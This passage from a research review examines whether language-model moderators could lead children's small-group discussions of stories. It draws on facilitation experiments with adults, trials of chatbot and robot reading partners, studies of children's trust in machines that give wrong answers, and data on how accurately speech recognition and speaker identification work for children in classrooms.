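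All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups with no facilitator (32.6 per cent). The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) both when the facilitator wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. The odds of success were therefore 2.69 times as high with either kind of facilitator as without one, though with so few groups the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 6.28.

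The facilitator received the conversation but not the candidates' ratings, so it did this without being able to give away the answer. Developers can't withhold the answer from a reading moderator in quite the same way, because it needs the passage. But they could let one model, which receives only the chat, decide when to nudge or summarise, and use a second model, which has the passage, only when a child asks about the text.

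Córdova and colleagues found that groups with the shared facilitator mentioned more of the hidden facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. But members' shares of the words were about as unequal as in groups with no facilitator, even though about 60 per cent of the people with a shared facilitator had received a nudge. A quiet member can change the decision with one short message containing a crucial fact, which would barely change that member's share of the words.

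Part of the gain may also have come simply from the facilitator helping people agree, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with a facilitator were far more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent about 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice. Helping people agree is useful in hiring, but in the argument about the fox and the barn door, Sylvia's refusal to agree kept the others thinking.

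An earlier experiment by Alsobay and others, which Córdova and colleagues summarise, used a similar task. Facilitation led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. The new result may be partly due to better design or a better model, but it would be good to see it repeated.

The charity and hiring results look contradictory until one compares what the groups had to do:

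| | Charity task | Hiring task | Reading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer? | No | Yes | For some questions |
| Who has the information? | Everyone has the same | Each member has some that the others lack | Everyone has the passage, but children notice different things |
| What counted as success? | Closer agreement | A unanimous vote for the best candidate | Better reasoning about the text |
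| How did groups do alone? | Close to full agreement | About a third succeeded | Varies with the class |

Facilitation helped where groups usually failed for a reason that a facilitator could address. A reading group is somewhat like the hiring task when each child has noticed a different clue about Mara, and it would be more like it if the teacher gave each child a different part of the story. The comparison doesn't hold for a question such as whether Mara was right to give the kite back, because no child has a fact that the others lack and the group doesn't need to agree.

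### What the moderator says, and who answers whom

*Moderation Matters* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests which kinds of remark improve conversation among adults learning English, although its moderators were human. The researchers recorded 17 spoken discussions on topics such as stress and romance. For six of the topics, one group of Chinese-speaking students had a moderator and another did not. GPT-4o's ratings of the quality of each person's conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.14 with a moderator and 3.41 without. The biggest differences were in how the conversations opened and closed, which is largely the moderator's job.

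The higher scores came with less talk from the students, which is a real drawback for people who had come to practise English. By the researchers' counts, moderators produced about half the sentences in moderated sessions. The students in a moderated session said an average of 293 sentences between them, compared with 421 in a session without a moderator.

Gao and colleagues tested ten kinds of moderator remark. Discussions scored higher in stretches where the moderator echoed a speaker, which meant supporting and adding to what the speaker had said, and lower where the moderator shared opinions. These were the only two statistically significant differences, both by a small margin. Moderators may have offered opinions because the conversation was already flagging.

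Even if echoing helps in a chat about stress, it is risky in a discussion of a story. Nobody can be wrong about what stresses them, so supporting a speaker doesn't reveal a correct answer. Supporting Nadia's answer about the foreign doctor would have the same effect as praising it. The moderator could acknowledge her without endorsing the answer, for instance by asking Owen what in the story might have made her think so.

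That question would also send the conversation back to the children, which a count of turns or words can't capture. *Ethics Training Agents* shows why this matters. In its ethics discussions, 45 undergraduates worked in groups of three, each with an LLM facilitator and three LLM participants with different ethical outlooks. Students put 59 of their 74 questions (79.7 per cent) to the models. If they had chosen at random among the three models and two people they could ask, the models would have received about 60 per cent.

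The students said that questioning a model was less awkward because a follow-up question to another person might sound like an attack, even though they rated the other people's contributions more highly. One moderator distracts a children's group less than three artificial classmates would, but a child unsure of Ben's idea could still find it easier to ask the moderator about it than to ask Ben. A log of how often children reply to one another would show this.

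The facilitator in that study also controlled the speaking order. Students pressed a button to raise a hand, and the software put them in a random order. Many liked the structure, but some complained that they couldn't interrupt, which made it hard to explore an idea in depth. Strict turns may have the same drawback for children. Sylvia's objections about the fox, for example, worked because she could make them at once.

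### From adults to children

Some of these findings depend more on the amount of text in a chat than on the readers' age. GPT-5 mini's 579 words in five minutes come to 116 words a minute, which a group has to read while thinking and typing. *Ethics Training Agents* found in trials that long messages tired university students. It limited each message to 150 characters and slowed the models to a reading speed of 150 words a minute. Eight-year-olds would need shorter messages, easier words and longer gaps between messages.

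Typing also changes who gets to take part. In the charity study, three adults with no facilitator wrote a total of 134 words in five minutes, or about nine words a minute each. They could all type at once, so a talkative member did not stop the others from writing. In a spoken discussion only one child can comfortably talk at a time, so Ben's long answer takes time that Aisha could have used. Speaking turns may therefore be shared much less evenly in a classroom than in these chats. A moderator would have more to correct, but each of its interruptions would also take more speaking time away from the children.

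The adults were strangers of roughly equal standing who would probably never meet again, but classmates already know who the good readers are, and a quiet child may have had months to learn that others will answer first. Adults can also reject a summary they disagree with, whereas children may treat the moderator's words as the teacher's or ignore the moderator altogether. We therefore can't use the 5.5-point shift in the charity study to predict how far a moderator would steer children.

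Five minutes is also short compared with the Swiss discussions of stories, which lasted about fifteen. A longer discussion gives a moderator more chances both to draw someone in and to settle an argument too early. A class might hold discussions every week, and Parisi and colleagues suggest that people's liking for the facilitator may partly reflect its novelty, which would wear off.

Córdova and colleagues excluded four groups from their analysis because a member of each had sent no messages. They had set this rule in advance, and it makes sense in an experiment about sharing information. In a school, though, a teacher would most want to know whether the moderator had helped groups with a silent member.

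## Controlled trials with children: learning and trust in mistaken answers

In several controlled trials, children who read with a machine learned about as much as children who read with an adult. These trials tested the children's understanding of the text, which the experiments with adult groups did not. The trials with children show more about a machine's questions and feedback than about how it would moderate a group discussion.

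### Reading with a chatbot, a teacher or a parent

In *Chatbot versus preservice teacher-led reading in primary schools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 127 primary pupils in mainland China to three groups. One group read a plain text with a chatbot that read aloud, asked questions and gave feedback. Another read with preservice (trainee) teachers, and the third read on their own.

The chatbot raised overall comprehension scores about as much as the trainee teachers did. Its pupils also scored higher on inferential reading, which covers questions like why Mara gives the kite back. Pupils who began as weaker and less motivated readers gained the most. Engagement, which the researchers rated from video, statistically accounted for at least part of the gain in inference. The chatbot's questions may have kept weaker readers involved, but pupils may also have been more engaged because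 they understood more.

Trainee teachers are an easier comparison for the chatbot than experienced ones. The researchers also don't mention random assignment or a delayed test in their abstract, or say whether each pupil had the chatbot to themselves.

*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask questions and builds on the child's answers. Each child read an e-book with either a parent or a bilingual LLM agent in the parent's role, so the trial did not involve group discussion. The children who read with the agent did better on comprehension than those who read with a parent, and about as well on vocabulary and retelling the story, in both immediate and delayed tests.

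Children showed more emotional engagement and talked more about the story with a parent, but they paid more visual attention and showed more behavioural engagement with the agent. The parents' advantage is the more worrying result for using an agent as a discussion moderator, because discussions are meant to get children talking about the text. The agent's lead in comprehension might also shrink if the story were in the family's own language, since some parents may not have been confident in English.

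Another randomised trial suggests that a different group of children benefits. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues studied 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, with an average age of nearly six. Each child was paired with a chatbot or a person, and the partner either used dialogic reading or did not. The chatbot supported story comprehension and word learning about as well as the person did. But the children whose comprehension benefited from the chatbot were those who already had stronger language skills.

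Zhou and colleagues found that weaker readers gained most, so the two results seem to conflict. This may be because a kindergartener has to follow a spoken conversation, while a primary pupil can usually look back at the text. If so, a spoken moderator could be least useful to the children in a mixed group who most need help.

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks. Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *We are stronger together*, randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners to read mathematical storybooks with a parent, a robot or both. A comparison group read with a parent who did not use dialogic prompts. Children who read with a parent and a robot made the largest gains in mathematical language and numeracy, and these gains were still present at a delayed test. Children who read with the robot alone made smaller gains in mathematical language and none in numeracy.

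A research assistant secretly operated the robot in the sessions with a parent, so two people contributed to the best result. This makes the trial weaker evidence for keeping an adult involved than it appears, and it can't show that an automatic robot would do as well beside a parent.

None of the four abstracts gives the number of errors the machine made. The good results suggest that any errors did limited damage on average, but some children may still have given a sound answer and been told it was wrong. Researchers can also keep many errors from reaching children, as in the maths trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), where human tutors checked every message the model drafted.

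### What a trial with groups would need

No controlled trial seems to have tested an LLM moderating a group of children as they discuss a text. Results from one-on-one use can't fill this gap, because a child alone with a chatbot gets every question and all the feedback. In a group of five, she might get one question in five and hear her classmates answer the rest, so she could be much less engaged.

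A proper trial would compare groups led by a model with groups led by a teacher and with groups that had no leader, since the children who argued about the fox managed without one. It would have to be large. Researchers usually express gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a child in the middle of the class past about 8 per cent of her classmates. If children worked separately, researchers would need about 392 children in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size.

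Children in the same discussion influence one another, so their scores are not independent. If groups have *m* members and scores within a group correlate at *ρ*, the number of children needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, which brings the number to 627 children, or about 157 groups, in each condition. The Swiss trial of teacher-led discussions had 159 filmed groups in total. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and adjusting for each child's earlier test scores would reduce the number needed, but a convincing trial would still need many schools.

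### When learners can get the answer

The trials of reading partners used software designed to ask questions, but children can also use a language model to get answers. An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high-school maths classes shows why that can be a problem. Some students practised with a fairly unrestricted assistant based on GPT-4, others used a version with guardrails that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI.

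According to the summary in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), access to AI improved students' practice scores. But when everyone took an exam without help, the students who had used the unrestricted assistant did worse than those who had never had AI. The guardrails reduced this loss but did not produce a gain over the control group. Practice scores alone would have made the unrestricted assistant look like a success, much as the log in the "Magic Apples" example made the moderator look better than it was.

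Later experiments show that access to answers doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in half of the sessions, chosen at random, and those who did mostly used ChatGPT. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 63.5 per cent and the others 56.3 per cent. A week later the scores were 53.9 and 50.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

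The effect seemed to depend on what students asked the AI to do. Those who had it write for them submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but when they wrote without AI a week later, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. Students who had mainly asked for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test. However, only 9 per cent of the AI users had relied on it purely to do the work. Students also chose how to use it, so those who delegated may have been less interested to begin with.

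Experiments that randomly assign students to be steered towards doing their own thinking give better evidence on this point. Contractor and Reyes identified six, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the two versions of the assistant was 0.18 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues studied reading comprehension, which is closer to a story discussion, and found that requiring secondary pupils to take notes while using AI raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Of the other two experiments, one tested a tutor that guided students and the other tested written advice on using AI. Neither made a clear difference to what students learned.

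There are also signs of harm in ordinary schoolwork. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary students, in which AI use was associated with lower exam scores, mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) summarises an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 153 Taiwanese high-school students in a programming course. Those who used ChatGPT for three weeks ended up with lower achievement and less confidence in their abilities. The researchers blamed unclear explanations, errors and over-reliance, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

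None of these students were in primary school, and most could decide whether to ask for an answer. A child in a group has less control, because she hears the answer whenever a classmate gets the moderator to reveal it. The tests with simulated students suggest that this could happen even with a moderator instructed to withhold answers.

On the other hand, the students in these experiments could consult AI throughout their practice, so hearing one answer too early in a fifteen-minute discussion would probably do much less harm. The bigger risk is that children who get answers week after week miss the practice in reasoning that discussions are meant to provide. A comprehension quiz on the same story might not detect this loss, because a child who heard the answer could repeat it. A better test would have each child write alone about an unfamiliar story, as researchers did with Collaborative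 Reasoning.

### How quickly children stop trusting a machine that is wrong

Young children lose trust in a machine when they see it make mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play a word-guessing game over Zoom. Each child's partner was either a small humanoid robot or a young woman, shown in prerecorded videos. For each of eight strange objects, the partner suggested one of three made-up names, and then the child chose one. The partner was right four times and then wrong four times. After every turn, the experimenter told the child which answers had been correct.

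| Turn | What the child had seen before choosing | Children who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 61–62% |
| 6 | Four right answers and one wrong one | 57–68% |
| 7 | Four right answers and two wrong ones | 25–43% |
| 8 | Four right answers and three wrong ones | 18–25% |

A child choosing at random would have followed the partner a third of the time. The ranges cover different versions of the game, in which the partner admitted a mistake, admitted it and apologised, or boasted of giving the wrong answer on purpose. The last two rows exclude the version in which the woman boasted, where only 7 and 11 per cent of children followed her.

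Children trusted the partner somewhat less after its first mistake. While it was still giving right answers, between 68 and 100 per cent of children followed it, depending on the turn and the version of the game. Most still followed it after one mistake, but older children were less likely than younger ones to do so if it had admitted the mistake without apologising. After two mistakes, children followed the partner no more often than chance would predict. Overall, they trusted the robot and the woman about equally. Older children were warier than both younger children and adults who played the same game.

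After an apology for wrong answers, older children went on trusting the robot for longer than they trusted a woman who also apologised. But the robot in the game kept giving wrong answers after it apologised, so the extra trust only led children to make more mistakes. The result is therefore a weak reason for developers to make a moderator apologise for its mistakes.

In another experiment, by Li and Yow, children aged three to five also considered whether a human or robot had been accurate. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, younger children were more willing to accept new information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes a different experiment in which children preferred the robot even when both had been reliable, though older children leaned more towards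 the human. These results don't show that children generally trust machines more or less than people.

The bigger difficulty in applying this research to a reading group is that the experimenter announced every error. If a moderator mistakenly tells Ben that he has made a good point about Mara returning the kite after the competition, the children have to notice the mistake themselves before it can affect their trust. Unlike the children in the word game, though, they have a passage to check.

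### Whether children notice errors on their own

Younger children seem to be worse at noticing errors. In *Age Related Differences in Children’s Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard showed children aged seven to fourteen pairs of statements from chatbots, doctors or other adults and asked which speaker had made an error. Younger children found the error less often. This is an early result from 149 of a planned 288 children, but the age range includes the age at which schools begin small-group text discussions.

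Teenagers may also have trouble telling poor answers from good ones. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, asked 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 to solve six science problems each with ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers rated the quality of its answers, which few of the other studies did. The pupils accepted 71.4 per cent of the answers the researchers rated poor and 75.9 per cent of those rated good. The pupils asked only 22 follow-up questions across all their tasks.

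The 71.4 per cent probably exaggerates how often pupils were fooled. Poor answers were mostly vague or superficial, and pupils could rate each answer "not useful", "general or incomplete" or "useful". The researchers counted "general or incomplete" as acceptance, so a pupil who correctly rated a vague answer that way was still recorded as accepting it. But pupils accepted poor and good answers at such similar rates that they do not seem to have been good at telling them apart. A current model would give fewer poor answers than ChatGPT 3.5, which is very old, but pupils might not be any better at spotting those that remained.

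Pupils who said they already knew about the topic were, if anything, worse at judging the answers. This seems to contradict *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), which found that prior knowledge helps children tell whether a chatbot is correct. Both findings could be true if what pupils say they know differs from what they actually know. A child who has just read the story does know something about it, but a confident child who misread it may not reread it.

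*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* also found that children trust a chatbot more when it bases its answers on sources they have given it. In a reading group, quoting the passage gives children something to check, but it could also make a bad interpretation more convincing. For example, a moderator could accurately quote the sentence in which Mara looks over at the woodpile, then wrongly claim that it proves she felt guilty.

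A short lesson can make pupils check a chatbot's answers more. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave some pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, pupils used a chatbot for science problems, some of which came with a suggested question that left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop used these questions 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for those who had not. When they used one, they followed it up 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

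The final sample had 116 pupils, and another 27 attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. There was no delayed test, so the study can't show whether the habit lasted beyond two days. In a simpler lesson, younger children could look for the sentence in the story that supports or contradicts what the moderator said, but nobody seems to have tested this.

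Classmates can also prompt one another to check. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 middle-school girls screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of which were wrong. The girls judged the wrong answers to be correct in 59 per cent of their assessments. Neat presentation was part of the reason. For example, many of the girls believed incorrect instructions for a word processor because the steps were numbered. The girls became more sceptical after the researchers revealed the errors.

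In one workshop, 8 of 12 girls accepted a wrong answer to a long multiplication, but in the other only 5 of 14 did. Some girls in the second workshop had noticed something odd in the working and started doing the calculation themselves, and others saw them and did the same. With so few girls and no random assignment, the two workshops may have differed in other ways. The girls were looking at screenshots, so they could not question ChatGPT, and it could not defend its answer.

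Checking an answer against a story is usually quicker than doing long multiplication. If the moderator agrees with Ben that Mara returned the kite after the competition, Aisha can find the relevant sentence in a few seconds. She is more likely to look if she has already seen the moderator make a mistake, or if another child has started turning back through the pages.

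## Observations of children in groups with a talking machine

Very few researchers have watched a group of children talk with a language model in the same room. *PeerGPT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first close study of a model as moderator. The researchers ran two design workshops on cities and nature in 2050, each lasting about two hours with three children aged 11 or 12. GPT-3.5 took part in both as "Blue", through a tablet and a synthetic voice.

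### Three boys and a moderator called Blue

In one workshop, Blue was the moderator for three boys, who played a designer, a scientist and an engineer. It introduced each stage, set the speaking order, answered questions and summarised what the boys had said. In the other workshop, Blue played the engineer and a 12-year-old boy moderated.

As a moderator, Blue kept the stages roughly on time. It produced 129 of the 583 segments of speech (22 per cent), slightly less than an equal share for one of four speakers. Its share of the words was probably larger, because some of its messages were long. The boys tended to ignore the long messages. When Blue asked them to share what they had found out about the environment, one boy, who was playing with his stationery, said, "What are we going to do?"

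The boys also talked less freely with each other while Blue was leading, and tended to report their ideas one at a time. They talked more openly when they began building their model and Blue spoke less. At one point the engineer came under pressure to speak first, and another boy added, "Go, go, hurry up." The engineer fell silent, and Blue did not step in quickly enough to help. A teacher would probably have seen the problem in his face, but in a transcript "hurry up" could pass for an invitation to take part.

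The boy who moderated the other group summarised more briefly than Blue, and he used Blue's suggestions to ask the others what they thought. The two groups contained different children, which could explain the contrast, so it doesn't establish that a child should moderate and the model should supply ideas. For the second group, Liu and colleagues report 612 segments, 369 from children and 57 from Blue, which leaves 186 unexplained.

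A study of one moderated group can show that something can go wrong, and sometimes how, but not how often. If a problem affected half of all groups, such a study would miss it half the time. Successes are just as hard to generalize from, so Blue's timekeeping is weak evidence that models keep time well.

GPT-3.5 is also very old, and a current model would be much better at keeping its messages short. It would still need some way to notice that a boy had gone quiet because he was uncomfortable. Blue may have been slow partly because of the set-up. Liu and colleagues describe a device for voice output but no speech recognition, so someone may have been passing on to Blue what the boys said.

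No later study seems to have tested a newer model in the same role with real children. Tahir and colleagues, who set out to improve on PeerGPT, used simulated pupils. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026) still uses a 2024 study of peer agents as its example of children learning together. The closest newer evidence comes from studies in which models talked with groups of children but did not moderate their discussions.

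### A talking globe in a Swedish classroom

In *Children's Expectations, Engagement, and Evaluation of an LLM-enabled Spherical Visualization Platform*, Fälton, Strömstedt and colleagues (2026) brought a globe 76 centimetres across to two classes of nine- and ten-year-olds. The 33 pupils asked it questions about the Earth and space in groups of eight to ten. OpenAI's gpt-realtime, a model that takes in and produces speech, answered aloud and changed the picture on the globe. An educator from a science centre led the sessions, and an engineer looked after the microphone.

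In the first session, the microphone went to pupils who raised their hands, and some dominated while others said nothing. The adults then passed it along the rows in a fixed order, and every child asked at least one question. This is useful for anyone designing a moderator, because a simple rule reduced unequal participation without involving the model.

The model had more trouble picking up the children's speech. It understood them reliably only when they spoke directly into the microphone. If a child moved while talking, it often picked up only part of the question, guessed the rest and sometimes answered a question the child hadn't asked. Twenty of 31 children still called the system easy to use, fun or exciting. Ten mentioned problems, and one said that it felt "born yesterday".

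These children were asking questions, whereas children in a reading group mostly answer them. A moderator's job is probably harder in a reading group, because a child working out why Mara gave the kite back will hesitate more than one who has planned a question about Saturn.

Each time a child talks, a voice moderator has to decide when the child has finished, work out what was said and who said it, and reply. A model like gpt-realtime combines some of these steps, but it can still get any of them wrong, and the mistakes affect some children more than others.

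### Deciding when a child has finished

Voice systems commonly treat a silence of a certain length as the end of a turn. The model in the globe replied as soon as a child stopped speaking and could not tell a pause for thought from a finished question. Sievers (2025), in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, reports the same problem with Pepper, a robot that used GPT-4 to teach biology to German ninth-graders in groups of four or five. He advises people not to pause mid-sentence to think when they talk to the robot, but admits that this is hard for adults too.

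It is also bad advice for a discussion. Suppose Aisha says "Because she…" and stops to think. The software ends her turn, and the moderator thanks her and calls on Ben, who answers without a pause. Aisha has lost her turn because she was thinking, and the log shows an unfinished answer. Children speaking their second language would probably lose more turns this way than fluent speakers.

Developers can make the software wait longer. A three-second wait, which Rowe recommended to teachers, could let Aisha finish her sentence and give her classmates time to think. But a busy classroom may never be silent for that long. Bradford, Krishnaswamy and Blanchard (2025) note in *The Impact of Background Speech on Interruption Detection in Collaborative Groups* that overlapping speech is everywhere when several groups talk at once.

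### Working out the words

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software adds enough words.

Speech recognisers have become much better at transcribing children. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier test of recognisers from about 2016, most of which could not correctly transcribe anything a child said. Recognisers still make more errors with children than with adults. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* gives error rates as low as 5 per cent for adults in real-world settings and 11 to 18 per cent for children with the same models.

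Age makes a large difference. Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, tested a recogniser from the chipmaker NVIDIA before and after extra training on children's speech:

| Age | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 58.2% | about 37% |
| 5–7 | 34.2% | about 15% |
| 8–11 | 14.7% | about 8.5% |

Part of the difference comes from the recordings, because the children aged 8 to 11 mostly read long sentences aloud, while many of the younger ones said single words. But the pattern also appears when all the children read aloud. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) found that a small version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had an error rate of 84.6 per cent for children in kindergarten, 37.5 per cent in first grade and 17.5 per cent in fourth grade. More than half of the kindergarten errors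 were words the child had not said.

Singh and colleagues also found that the recognisers made many errors on recordings with few words. Training on children's speech made them less sensitive to age and pronunciation, but short recordings remained a problem. Children in a reading group make many short remarks, such as "no, she didn't" or "same".

Speech recognisers are improving quickly. In DrivenData's 2026 competition, *On Top of Pasketti*, the winners cut the error rate of the best existing model for children's speech by more than half. The main contest scored the words a child meant to say and ignored sounds like "uh". That is sensible for a transcript, but a moderator could use an "uh" as a sign that the child hasn't finished speaking.

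### Why good scores may not carry over to a group

Many of the best speech-recognition results come from MyST, a collection of recordings of pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual science tutor. Southwell, Ward and colleagues reached an error rate of 9.2 per cent on it by training Whisper on children's speech and classroom noise. The best recogniser tested in *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had an error rate of 14.8 per cent.

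However, The Learning Agency explains that these pupils wore or held close-range noise-cancelling microphones and pressed the space bar while they spoke. The key presses marked the start and end of each turn, and the software had to process only one child's speech. In Feng and colleagues' tests on recordings of conversations between children and clinicians during autism assessments, the lowest error rate was 40.2 per cent.

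Speech recognition can be even less accurate in group work. *Automatically Detecting Confusion and Conflict During Collaborative Learning* (2024) compared three widely used recognisers on noisy recordings of learners working together. Google's was the most reliable, with an average error rate of 78 per cent. Whisper's worst result was 538 per cent, or more than five errors for every word spoken. Current recognisers would probably do better, but they still have to handle background noise from other children. According to *Continued Pretraining for Domain Adaptation of Wav2vec2.0 in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), public training data rarely includes this kind of noise, which gets worse as classes get larger.

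### Whose words go missing

Accent and dialect also affect speech recognition, although most of the evidence comes from adults. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises a 2020 study in which five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases. In later tests, Whisper recognised native speakers better than non-native ones.

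Using a larger speech recognition model doesn't necessarily reduce differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the largest of three Whisper models had a smaller gap between ethnic groups than the other two but a larger gap between accents, mainly because it added words to its transcripts of people with Indian accents.

These gaps have a bigger effect on whole sentences. Suppose a child says, "Because she was scared that somebody saw her." If each of the eight words has a 19 per cent chance of error, the recogniser gets the whole sentence right 19 per cent of the time (0.81^8). If the chance is 35 per cent, that falls to 3 per cent. Real errors cluster, and many are harmless, so these figures exaggerate the damage. Still, a child whose speech is harder for the software to recognise will more often have to repeat herself, or hear the moderator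 correct something she didn't say.

A language model can often repair a garbled sentence from context, but this is risky when the context includes an answer key. If the speech recogniser catches only "because she was" and the key has "she felt guilty", the model could fill in "guilty" and praise the child for an idea she never had.

Some groups also mix languages. *Spanish and English Phoneme Recognition by Training on Simulated Classroom Audio Recordings* (2022) describes an after-school programme where four to six pupils, most of whom spoke both English and Spanish, shared one microphone. A speech recogniser there has to handle both languages as well as the noise. Disability can also affect recognition. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, recognition was worse for children with more severe signs of autism, both in those aged eight or younger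 and in older children.

### Working out who is speaking

A machine moderator that transcribes every word correctly can still attribute it to the wrong child. In *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments*, Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the speaker of each turn in eight maths lessons. They had a recording of each consenting child reading aloud for 30 to 60 seconds. Matching voices to these recordings identified the right pupil 39.0 per cent of the time.

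They then added clues from the transcript. If a teacher asks "What do you think, Jason?", the next speaker is probably Jason. This raised accuracy to 50.3 per cent, but the result depended heavily on how long the pupil spoke:

| Length of turn | Share of pupils' turns | Right pupil named |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 50% | 41.0% |
| 1–3 seconds | 34% | 55.0% |
| 3–5 seconds | 9% | 62.2% |
| 5–10 seconds | 5% | 74.5% |
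| Over 10 seconds | 2% | 79.2% |

The classes had 15 to 35 pupils, so a system that had to choose between four or five children should do better. But Chrzan and colleagues left out turns that people could not attribute to anyone, which a live moderator would also have to handle. The system told pupils from the teacher with 99.3 per cent accuracy.

Mistakes about who is speaking tend to make participation look more equal than it is. Suppose Nadia speaks 20 times in a discussion, Owen 12, Femi 7 and Ruth once, and that the software names the right child 70 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. On average, the log will show 16 turns for Nadia, 11.2 for Owen, 8.2 for Femi and 4.6 for Ruth. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used with adult groups, falls from 0.39 to 0.23. A moderator that relied on this log would have little reason to invite Ruth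 to speak.

Real mistakes would be less evenly spread. If the moderator asks Ruth a question and Nadia answers instead, software that uses names as clues to who is speaking may record Nadia's words as Ruth's. The moderator would then wrongly count Ruth as having answered.

### Replying at the right length and level

The model in the globe sometimes gave distances in light years, mentioned chemical elements or put too much into one answer. It also had no cue for when to stop, so a child with a follow-up question had to wait for it to finish. In a reading group, a long or difficult reply would mostly benefit the children with the largest vocabularies. A child who hadn't understood the question might then seem to have nothing to say.

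Asking pupils whether they liked the machine may not reveal these problems. After the robot's third visit, Sievers surveyed 18 students aged 14 to 17. They gave the robot about 24 out of 30 for competence, although it had often failed to understand people. All 18 said it had taught the material appropriately, at least in part.

### Robots that try to include everyone

Researchers were using robots to influence groups well before language models could hold a conversation. In *Social Mediation through Robots*, Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,633 publications and found 89 designs for doing this, which they sorted into 11 approaches. Their review covers work by Gillet and others on helping children include one another and, in a later study, on using a robot's gaze to balance participation.

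Gaze is an appealing way for a robot to moderate because the robot can invite a child to speak without taking up speaking time. A tablet like Blue's can't do this. But the robot still needs speaker identification or a camera to detect who has been quiet. Weisswange and colleagues also use balanced participation as a proxy for how well a group is doing, so a robot might balance participation without improving the discussion.

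Charisi and colleagues compared children who worked with a reliable robot with children whose robot was unreliable. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (Eggers and Sievers, 2026) reports that the children with the reliable robot did better on the task, but those with the unreliable one had more social interaction about it. A moderator's mistakes could also get children talking, though it would be unwise to rely on this.

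Eggers and Sievers took a Pepper robot to a German kindergarten, where it led music activities for groups of six to ten children aged three to six. They considered using a language model but chose a fixed script. Their notes on two visits suggest that the children joined in most when the robot played songs and acted as a companion, and less when it gave instructions. They did no systematic analysis, so this is only an impression.

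### Workarounds and what they cost

Eggers and Sievers didn't trust speech recognition with such young children, so they put a green "yes" button and a red "no" button on the robot's tablet. This also avoided the confusion of several children answering at once. The buttons work well for yes-or-no questions such as "Do you want to hear that rhythm again?"

Yes-or-no buttons would work badly for discussing a story. "Why does Mara give the kite back?" would have to become "Did Mara feel guilty?", which gives away the answer. A child who guesses will be right half the time, and a child who thinks Mara was afraid has no button for that answer. With one tablet for the whole group, whoever reaches it first answers for everyone.

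Sievers found something similar with the older students. A true-or-false quiz on the robot's statements ran smoothly because the students' replies were short. The robot was more likely to misinterpret longer replies, and he concluded that extended discussion would be difficult with the technology he had. Poor speech recognition therefore pushes developers towards quiz questions, which are the least useful kind for teaching children to argue about a text.

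Passing a microphone around keeps the questions open and brings in quiet children. It also lets the software identify who is speaking, if everyone keeps to the order. But children can't respond to one another quickly. Sylvia would have had to wait for the microphone each time she doubted the fox. Fälton and colleagues saw that the fixed order let pupils plan their questions in advance, but a child who is rehearsing her own question may not be listening to the others.

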